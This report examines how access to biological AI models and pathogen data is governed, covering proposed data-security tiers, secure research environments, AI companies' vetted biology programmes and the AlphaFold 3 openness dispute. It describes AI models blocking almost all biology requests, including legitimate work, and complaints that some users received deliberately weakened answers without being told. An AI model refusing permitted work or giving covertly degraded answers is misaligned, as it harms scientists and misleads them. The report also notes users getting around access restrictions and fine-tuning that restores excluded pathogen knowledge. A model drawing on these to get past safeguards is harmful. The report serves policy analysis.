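The framework relies on licences to control what happens after a download. At level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. A level 2 licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. Licences at levels 3 and 4 should forbid all sharing, and developers might ask users to sign them, since people rarely read the terms they click through online.

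A licence gives the developer grounds to complain or sue, but it can't bring a copied model back. If the student with the gene-therapy model gives it to a friend, the host may never find out. Even if the host does, a small university laboratory might not be able to afford a lawsuit, especially against someone in another country. After a single leak, other people can get the model without being checked.

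Carter and Butchello recognise this problem and would release only level 1 tools to everyone. For riskier tools, they suggest a protected computing system where approved users can work with the weights but can't download them. This would suit someone who wants to inspect or adapt a model, but it wouldn't help the student, whose patient data can't leave the laboratory, unless the host could install the system there.

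Access is stricter still in one of the six case studies, which covers a US national laboratory's detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. The government sponsor told the team to restrict access to the model. Federal agencies describe a scenario, and the team runs the model and briefs them on the results. Outsiders can't copy the model because they never handle it. But each run needs so much computing that the agencies can't use the model as often as they might, and the team has found few journals willing to publish results from a model that other scientists can't examine.

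## The case for restricting the most sensitive training data

A host can keep a risky model on its own computers, but someone else may be able to train a similar one. Much of the code is free, and anyone with money can rent computing power. New data on pathogens are harder to get, because somebody has to run the experiments, which takes expertise as well as money. Fordham University law professor Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and their colleagues therefore want governments to control the data. They proposed this in February 2026 in an article in *Science* and in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

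Most proposals for making AI safer apply after the training data is chosen, when a developer trains a model, guards its weights or teaches it to refuse requests. Some developers already practise data exclusion, leaving selected data out of training. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out certain viral sequences, and their models did worse on virus-related tasks. But these developers had to guess what to leave out. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* quotes Pannu as saying there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks".

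Excluding data also does less good if anyone can download it. Within a month of Evo 2's release, a user had added pathogen data back and shared the resulting model, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that in tests on protein models, data exclusion was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

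If fewer people could get the data for that kind of fine-tuning, developers could release their models openly with less worry. Bloomfield and colleagues think their plan could help open-source AI for this reason. A scientist who dislikes restrictions on models might accept a few closed datasets in exchange for open models, though this works only if the data aren't already public.

### Five levels of data

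The proposal sorts data about pathogens, mainly viruses, into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None, though a provider may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with monitoring |
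| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | How a virus with pandemic potential in humans could become worse than its natural form | Advance screening |

Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it, so a BDL-3 user would also need an accredited identity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, describes the top level of the *Science* version as including government review of what researchers produce and strict control over any model they train.

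The BDL names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate, so data from a level 3 laboratory don't automatically belong in BDL-3.

Sorting data by what a model could learn from it avoids two problems with a simple list of dangerous viruses. A list would treat all data about a listed virus alike, including data that would teach a model nothing harmful, and it would miss any virus that nobody had thought to add. But a list would be easier to apply, because sorting requires somebody to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone has trained one on it. Scientists can't yet do this reliably, and Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" for others to test.

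### Logs, watermarks and decoys

At BDL-1, a data provider would keep an audit log of who opened or changed each dataset and when. Cryptographic signatures would reveal any tampering with the log. The provider would also limit how much each person could download in a given period, since most research doesn't need everything at once.

Software could then look for unusual behaviour, such as a scientist downloading far more than usual a week before leaving a job, or an account becoming active in an unexpected country. It can detect this without reading anybody's research. However, this requires good records of ordinary use, which providers don't have yet. Until they do, the software will probably flag a lot of innocent people.

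The proposal adds physical security keys and watermarks from BDL-2 upwards. A watermark is a hidden identifier that links a copy of the data to the person who received it, so that officials can trace a leak. A provider can hide one in DNA by replacing some three-letter "words" with others that stand for the same amino acid, which leaves the protein unchanged. Such marks don't reliably survive editing or laboratory work, and a dishonest user might try to plant somebody else's. The swaps could also make the data worse for training a genome model, which learns from the DNA letters themselves.

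Providers could also plant decoys, false records that few legitimate projects would have a reason to open. Opening one would raise an alarm. But decoys must look realistic enough to fool a thief, so they might also fool an honest researcher.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties, and some of the methods they suggest for the highest levels are further from routine use. One would recognise users by how they type and move the cursor, which requires tracking each person for months. Their table of controls is better read as a research agenda than as a specification that the staff of a small database could implement next year.

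Logs and watermarks may deter leaks by showing who was responsible, but like the licences on downloaded models, they can't recover a copy. The proposal therefore relies on keeping BDL-3 and BDL-4 data in one place.

### How a trusted research environment works

A trusted research environment is a secure computing system where approved researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Health researchers already use several, including OpenSAFELY in England, which lets them study patients' medical records without receiving copies.

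Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who take a common drug are more likely to die of Covid-19. The researcher writes a program and tests it on made-up records in the same format as the real ones. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records inside a secure system, and a person checks the results before they leave that system. If a table shows that only two patients in some group died, the checker may remove that number, because it could help someone identify them. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of the programs that researchers run, so outsiders can see what they did with the records.

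Many of these environments follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues apply it to pathogens. For safe people, the host would confirm each researcher's identity and might require biosecurity training. For safe projects, researchers and their institutions would sign agreements to do only work that is in the public interest. Safe data means storing only what a project needs. In health research this often involves replacing names with codes, while a pathogen database might offer numerical summaries of sequences instead of the sequences. A safe setting has no incoming internet connection, and the host controls what software people install. For safe outputs, the person who now checks results for private information would also look for dangerous sequences or instructions.

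The privacy comparison has helped the proposal seem familiar. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* notes that the *Science* article also cites All of Us, a health research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a health study, the individual records are sensitive and the researcher can usually publish the general findings, but with pathogen data the general findings may be the dangerous part.

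### Training a model inside and taking it away

That difference matters most when a researcher wants to train a large AI model on restricted data and leave with the weights. Nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its billions of weights, whereas a table of death rates takes only a few minutes to read.

A model's weights may contain pieces of its training data, which someone could later extract. Privacy researchers have developed training methods that make a model less likely to memorise individual records, but those methods are meant to leave the general patterns intact. Even if they prevented anyone from extracting the data, they wouldn't stop the model from learning how a virus becomes more dangerous, which is the ability the restrictions were supposed to contain.

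Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the raw weights of models trained on "high-hazard content". They don't specify which levels that covers. For other models, the environment could require safety tests before release and a list of forbidden uses, and the developers would have to agree to certain safeguards. Once the weights leave the environment, though, those promises are as hard to enforce as a licence.

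If the model's weights have to stay inside the secure system, restricting the data also restricts the model. The researcher would have to use the model there or persuade someone to offer it through an API, with the usual hosting costs. Storing numerical summaries instead of sequences wouldn't help much, because a genome model is trained on the sequences themselves.

Computing power is a more ordinary problem. Existing environments handle health statistics well but have no track record with large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that hosts may need special computing clusters or partnerships with big cloud companies. Fine-tuning an existing open model on a small restricted dataset would take much less computing power, so hosts could probably support that sooner.

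### The Pathogen Data Board

Under the proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules for classifying new pathogen data. The Board's design follows four principles, each meant to address a complaint about how the United States has overseen risky research.

The rules should be clear enough that two people would classify the same dataset the same way. Under existing US policy, scientists must judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, a standard Bloomfield and colleagues consider too vague. Their own definition of each restricted level uses the same phrase to describe what the data would teach a model, but they want the Board to replace such wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Precise rules will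 date quickly, so the Board would have to revise them regularly.

A neutral arbiter should enforce the rules. NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has written many of the existing safety rules and left universities to apply them through their own committees. Bloomfield and colleagues think that neither funders nor colleagues can be objective enough about the risks of a scientist's work. Under their proposal, a lead researcher would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision. The Board would review only the more worrying types of experiment. Universities could therefore still handle many cases, though with less room for judgement than they have now.

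Researchers should get decisions within a guaranteed time and be able to appeal to an independent body. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and their refusals are hard to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how long committees should have or what would happen if they missed the deadline. An overworked committee could release dangerous data by default if a late answer counted as approval, but the guarantee would do little to help researchers if it counted as refusal.

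The rules should also cover privately funded work. Many US research rules bind only institutions that take government money, but companies also study pathogens and train biological models. Covering everyone would probably take an act of Congress. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues would let NIH write a first version, as it did for research on human subjects and for genetic engineering. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, covers the use of NIH grant conditions to enforce such rules. Starting with NIH would be quick, but it would give up two of the four principles, because a funder would be the arbiter and privately funded laboratories would be exempt. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a system run only by NIH would be undesirable.

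Small laboratories couldn't afford to build their own secure environments. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared one, which could then charge fees to cover its running costs.

### The exemption for outbreaks

Restrictions would end for data about any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak, since public health agencies and vaccine developers need to share such data quickly. Stephen Turner admires the proposal, but in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) he examines how this exemption would have worked at the start of the pandemic.

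Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus worked. Moderna and BioNTech used the early data to choose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks that much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel that might not have met yet would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

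The first genome would have been less of a problem, because plain viral sequences are in BDL-1 and scientists would have needed only to register and accept monitoring. The studies that followed are the harder case. Turner wants an exemption that takes effect quickly and doesn't depend on a committee's deliberations.

One way to get that would be to lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities report a cluster of cases, and let the panel restore them later. But the panel couldn't recall data that people had already downloaded. Small outbreaks are far more common than pandemics, so an automatic rule might release a lot of sensitive data for outbreaks that soon died out. A slower rule would protect that data but might delay access by weeks at the start of the next pandemic.

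### Who supports the proposal

Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, and Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, described the paper as an open letter from them. The paper itself says only that more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference in February 2025.

That conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the proposal to it. Over the following months, its participants drafted 27 statements, known as entreaties, each of which needed the support of at least 10% of attendees. The entreaty on AI suggested "data access levels" modelled on biosafety levels, alongside measures such as watermarks and checks on users. Its co-authors included Eric Horvitz, Tessa Alexanian and James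 Diggans, who all worked on the Paraphrase Project. The entreaty also warned that many of the possible safeguards "have yet to be developed and/or adequately evaluated" (Bromberg, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*).

The endorsement came a year before the *Science* article. It shows that many specialists like the idea of controlling data, but it doesn't show whether they agree with these five levels or with a Pathogen Data Board.

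No government appears to have adopted the plan or formally answered it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found in August 2026 that the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. They recommend national tiers and faster access for accredited researchers. They also suggest building on an NIH system for human genetic data. In that system, a committee approves access to the more sensitive datasets, and researchers can use the most sensitive only in the cloud.

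Congress has paid more attention to making biological data easier to use than to restricting it. In June 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to give US researchers a single entry point to biological data, especially data that the government manages or funds. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, describes the bill in *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026). NSCEB's fact sheet, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), gives a cost of $340 million over the first three years and describes regular independent checks on cybersecurity, but doesn't mention biosecurity tiers. Easier access and tighter control could fit together, since one portal would be easier to guard than many scattered databases. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access as part of a more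 connected national data system.

### Public data, other routes and other countries

The proposal covers only new data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count more than 1,700 biological databases as of 2019, and the main collections of genetic sequences are mostly public. Controls on new BDL-1 sequences would therefore add little protection at first, since a developer could train on existing ones. The case is stronger for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where useful data is scarcer and future experiments may produce much more than scientists have now. Bloomfield and colleagues don't estimate how much high-level data is already online, so it is hard to say how soon the restrictions would make a difference.

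A model might also learn dangerous things from data that seem harmless. The framework's upper levels rest on the assumption that a model also needs experimental results, because cells and bodies are too complicated for sequences alone to reveal enough about how a virus behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. They write that the framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of such data. That revision could be disruptive, because it might mean much tighter control of ordinary sequences, which far more scientists use. Developers are also turning to synthetic data, which AI generates to resemble real measurements, and this could make a model's abilities depend less on laboratory work.

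The National Academies warned in 2025 that restricting "large swaths of data" would probably hinder research, and called it impractical because models depend on their data. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from the same dependence that a small amount of data is worth guarding. The two views are compatible as long as the restricted part stays small. The main concern is BDL-1, which could include new sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, although its controls are light.

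Other countries may not adopt similar rules, and any dataset they publish is available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in the long run the framework will work only if every country with significant biological laboratories takes part. The United States could still make some difference alone for a while, because it generates most of the high-level data, according to the notes to Pannu and Bloomfield's interview. It has also restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments, partly to limit the data that rival countries can produce.

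NSCEB assesses that China already keeps much of its own biological data from foreigners while using public data from the United States. Such restrictions protect a national advantage but don't stop misuse by people inside the country, so they aren't a substitute for shared rules. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that governments can reach an agreement, and cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for cooperation over data. The countries in that project agreed to publish their findings, which is probably easier than agreeing on what to withhold.

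## Access programmes run by AI companies

Controls on new pathogen data would have little effect on general-purpose models, which have already learned a lot of biology from public text. OpenAI and Anthropic instead limit what these models will do. Both companies think that their strongest models need strict biology safeguards when anyone can use them, but that scientists who pass a review should get more help from the models.

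### Why the public gets less

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the general public, could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that it could also give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The purpose of a request is often unclear, because ordinary medical research can involve dangerous material. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

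Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

The blocking depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. When a biology classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so an attached file can trigger a block even if the question is harmless, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It charges separately for the Opus answer, so a scientist whose request was wrongly blocked may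 pay for both.

The notice is important because a biologist who unknowingly got a deliberately weakened answer might waste weeks in the laboratory on bad advice. Fortune (2026) reported complaints about a different restriction on Fable, under which people doing AI research could get such answers without knowing it.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it. Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms, test results and clinical care. It still passes many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to Opus, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology.

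OpenAI takes a similar approach. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, a rating that calls for extra safeguards. Automated monitors on OpenAI's main public models can also block an unsafe answer as the model produces it. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

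### How an organisation gets approved

A small company that develops antiviral drugs, for example, can apply to OpenAI for fuller access if the public model keeps refusing its questions. An authorised representative submits the application, proves the company's identity and describes the research. OpenAI reviews the purpose of the work, who oversees it, and whether the company has adequate biosafety and security. If OpenAI approves, the company accepts extra terms and an administrator turns on access for particular employees. The model then gives them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI monitors their use and can withdraw access.

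OpenAI grants approval to organisations, and one laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone else with an email address at the same university. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, a doctoral student who wanted to use a gene-therapy model could apply alone and explain why their email address was unofficial. At OpenAI, the university or the head of the student's laboratory would have to apply.

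The security conditions are also stricter than that framework's checks for API users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to confirm that they have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or a break-in. These precautions are reasonable because one dishonest employee could misuse an approved account. A large drug company probably has them already, but a six-person laboratory may have to create them.

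### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI's trusted access programme for its main models lets vetted organisations use them for biology with fewer refusals. The approved uses are broad, including vaccine development, genomics, public health work, supervised teaching, and research to inform investment in life sciences companies. Applicants must show that the work fits their institution's mission. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

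OpenAI launched **GPT-Rosalind**, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only US business customers could apply at first. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, and its published prices took effect on 5 October.

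OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the version released in June not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on. OpenAI didn't train it specifically on virology, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on one test of virology troubleshooting, so for some sensitive subjects approved users mainly gain fewer refusals rather than greater expertise.

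OpenAI doesn't monitor GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in real time, so if the model fails to refuse a dangerous request, the user gets the answer and OpenAI can only investigate afterwards. It looks for misuse using automated classifiers, account and customer information, and sometimes a specialist's review. This makes the decision to approve a customer much more important than it would be for a public model.

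By late 2026 OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery customers need a further review to get Research access. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, presumably because it accepts a wider range of customers there.

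University laboratories in the United States can apply for free access to GPT-Rosalind, but this doesn't include the API. Laboratories elsewhere would normally need a paid agreement with OpenAI. Both groups can use the model only for internal work and can't build it into products for outsiders. According to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights or detailed error analyses, so users can't inspect it.

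**Rosalind Biodefense.** In May 2026 OpenAI began to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for people building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. OpenAI pays for their API use, according to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and other research teams can apply from any country, with projects such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early or developing treatments. OpenAI favours applicants with a clear plan to share their results.

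At the same time, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is using AI to design and evaluate possible treatments, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to add the model to a protein engineering system. CEPI, the vaccine funder that is building its own tiered system, also has access. One use was work on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which involved a strain with no licensed vaccine (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*).

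### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and specialised developers

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the public version, and Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has different safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations, including life scientists who apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that allow more biology work.

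For some work, safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 82.6%. At least on that test, a biologist who was refused Mythos but had a less restricted Opus wouldn't lose much.

Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. That may worry a company with valuable unpublished research. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which the data stay on the customer's systems and automated checks run there.

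Anyone can use the hosted version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 for noncommercial work, but only people with a noncommercial affiliation can download the model. This rule excludes drug companies even if their security is excellent, and might admit university laboratories whose security is poor. GPT-Rosalind, by contrast, started with business customers. EvolutionaryScale lets academics download only a smaller version of ESM3.

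| Programme | Who qualifies | What changes | What the company monitors | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main models | Vetted organisations with a biology purpose | More detail on dual-use subjects | Signs of abuse; customers must report incidents | OpenAI has sole discretion to suspend access |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations worldwide; free places for US university laboratories | A specialised model with fewer refusals | Use, security and changes of purpose | Applicants can ask OpenAI about the decision |
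| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams with defensive projects, from any country | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind | As for GPT-Rosalind | No detailed feedback; applicants can revise and resubmit |
| Anthropic's verification programme | Vetted life scientists | Mythos, and fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet | Prompts and responses, normally kept for 30 days for Mythos | Users can report wrongly blocked requests |
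| AlphaFold 3 | Noncommercial users only; downloads also require a noncommercial affiliation | Downloaders can run the model themselves | Hosted use only | Noncommercial users can still use the hosted version |
| ESM3 | API users; academics for the smaller model | Academics can run the smaller model themselves | API use only | The smaller model remains available to academics |

None of these companies appears to let rejected applicants appeal to anyone outside the company. IBBIS, which controls access to the Paraphrase Project's data, at least gives reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant dispute them. OpenAI says it gets too many Biodefense applications to explain each rejection. That is understandable for a free programme, but applicants who don't know why they were rejected may not be able to fix the problem.

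### What the companies have published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many organisations applied for biology access, how many it approved or how long the reviews took. In August 2026 Anthropic said only that it had enrolled its "first participants" in the programme for life scientists.

The main figure on blocked requests comes from Anthropic, whose tests found that the August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. This figure doesn't show how many of the requests still blocked were harmless, or whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one did. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. It has also said that biology is among the categories with its lowest rates of wrongly blocked requests, but it gives no numbers for either claim.

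Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 after noticing activity that looked like possible bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The users had got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. The case suggests that monitoring can pick up suspicious behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether monitoring would catch misuse by vetted customers, who have already given the company a plausible reason for sensitive requests.

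Vetting may also be weakest against some of the people Anthropic worries about most. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A government could employ real scientists at a real institution, and checks on identity and affiliation would find nothing wrong. The checks should do more to stop an individual with no scientific background, who would struggle to pass as a research organisation.

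### Safety and commercial interest

Critics say restrictions on biology also serve the companies' commercial interests. If the public model can't be used for professional biology, a scientist who needs that help has to become an approved customer. OpenAI now charges most GPT-Rosalind customers, and three large consulting firms help businesses adopt the model.

Anthropic also has a more direct conflict of interest. It has its own biology laboratory and drug programme, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), so a biotechnology company that asks for access to Mythos may be asking a future competitor for permission. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but such a refusal would be hard to detect because there are no figures on refusals and no outside appeal.

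The companies reply that the danger is real and the restrictions are temporary or adjustable. Anthropic accepted blocking many legitimate users because misuse could be catastrophic, and has since loosened the rules. It says it wants to give biologists its best models through trusted access. Strict safeguards also cost it business, since drug companies would presumably pay to use Fable if it worked for them.

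Both companies also offer some free or discounted access. Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists in August, and up to $50,000 in credits for individual research projects. Biologists and chemists on these schemes were limited to Opus models. Anthropic also said that projects in its rare disease programme might be eligible for exemptions from the biology classifiers. OpenAI pays for the Biodefense projects and offers anyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. In a June 2026 plan, OpenAI said its trusted partnerships would also produce evidence about what safeguards the models need.

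The companies' motives seem mixed rather than purely commercial, since a company that only wanted to sell more would be unlikely to block nearly all biology on its main public model. But offering free places doesn't resolve the complaint that companies judge their own applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from large customers they approve, and they would get the blame if an obscure applicant turned out to be dangerous. Both give them reason to favour big, established institutions, even if everyone who reviews the applications is honest.

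Publishing approvals and refusals by country and type of organisation would help show whether this happens. An outside reviewer could also check a sample of refusals, and there are European proposals to evaluate trusted access programmes independently.

Governments already have some influence over these programmes. Anthropic said in August that it was setting up its life sciences programme in partnership with the US government. The partnership could reduce the company's freedom to favour its own interests, but it also makes scientists' access depend on government policy. Mythos 5 was temporarily unavailable in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

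OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies before it launched Rosalind Biodefense. About a week earlier, President Trump had postponed signing an executive order that would have had the government examine the strongest AI models before their release. Buntz observed that this left OpenAI to set its own terms for giving government bodies early access.

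## The case for open release and what restrictions cost researchers

Many biologists think anyone should be able to download most biological models and data without asking permission, and that whoever wants to restrict a model should have to justify the restriction. Their field developed with free sequence databases and shared software. Companies that vet their users instead expect a scientist to give a good reason before getting a powerful model.

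Some supporters of restrictions accept much of the case for open release. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield and colleagues write that governments should be "wary of imposing barriers to data access", partly because free expression is important. RAND's assessors thought about half of the leading biological AI tools needed no immediate action. The dispute is mostly about the other half, and about how many harmless projects would suffer from controls on dangerous ones.

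### What people do with an open model

A scientist who reads that a model predicts protein shapes accurately will want to try it on proteins the developers didn't choose. A website is enough for a few tests. To find out why the model succeeds or fails, the scientist usually needs the code and the weights, and may have to retrain it on different data.

Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University used OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other people can retrain, to study what the model learns from its training data. Proteins contain coiled stretches called alpha helices and flatter ones called beta sheets. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, the system could predict the rough geometry of sheets even when trained only on helices, so it had apparently learned something more general than the shapes in its training data.

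Biosecurity researchers need experiments of this kind too. Data exclusion works only if a model can't infer what was excluded from the rest of its training data, and the most direct way to check is to train a model without the data and test it. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors ran a related test on Evo 2, whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data. After they fine-tuned the model on sequences from the excluded group, its predictions about those viruses improved. They could do this because the weights were public, so some of the evidence for restricting data came from an open model.

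Open release also saves money for researchers with small budgets. Few universities can afford to train a large model, but fine-tuning an existing one costs much less. A laboratory that studies a regional crop disease can adapt a free model without persuading a company that the disease is worth working on.

Defenders also benefit from open release. The Paraphrase team found the weakness in synthesis screening by using design software that anyone could download. A vaccine group with a model on its own computers can use it without waiting for permission when an outbreak begins, whereas the researchers who wanted AlphaFold 3 for mpox work lost several weeks.

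### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

The best-known dispute over access to a biological model began on 8 May 2024, when *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it provided only pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run) and a website limited to ten predictions a day. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists couldn't use it to test a new drug candidate, although the paper highlighted predictions of that kind.

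Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said scientists were trading emails within an hour. She and nine colleagues sent *Nature* a letter of protest on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

In the letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the absence of AlphaFold3's code had undermined peer review. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that even then it might not be possible to check it fully against the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought DeepMind had disclosed only enough for an announcement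 on its own website and that *Nature* had failed to enforce rules it applied to everyone else. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal considers biosecurity, among other things, when deciding whether a paper must come with code. An opinion article in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added risk.

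DeepMind's stated reason for restricting AlphaFold 3 was partly commercial. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reproduces a later *Nature* report in which the company said it had tried to balance research access against its business interests. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. Advocates of openness have reason to be wary after this, because an editor had cited safety to justify a restriction that the developer explained differently.

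The protest had some effect. After more than 500 people signed the protest letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and on 11 November 2024 it published the code for noncommercial use. Scientists with an academic affiliation could request the weights. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two or three days. But the affiliation requirement excluded scientists at companies and people with no institution. Several people who endorsed the letter described themselves as independent or unaffiliated.

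Other groups had already started to build their own versions. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with code and weights that companies could also use, and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. The OpenFold consortium followed with OpenFold3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that the chair of the consortium's executive committee works at a drug company, Psivant Therapeutics. Drug companies had a reason to help, since AlphaFold 3's licence barred them from using it.

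The restriction delayed outside scientists by about six months and made them rebuild something that already existed. The case is weaker evidence about restrictions meant for biosecurity, because DeepMind published a detailed description of its method and wasn't trying to stop competent people from repeating the work.

### Is a model what an attacker lacks?

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, responded to AlphaFold 3 by warning that "structure is not everything". A better prediction helps a drug company start, but it doesn't show that a drug will be safe or survive its passage through the body. Someone who wanted to cause harm would have similar trouble, because they would have to turn a computer file into a working virus or toxin, and most of the ways to fail come after the design.

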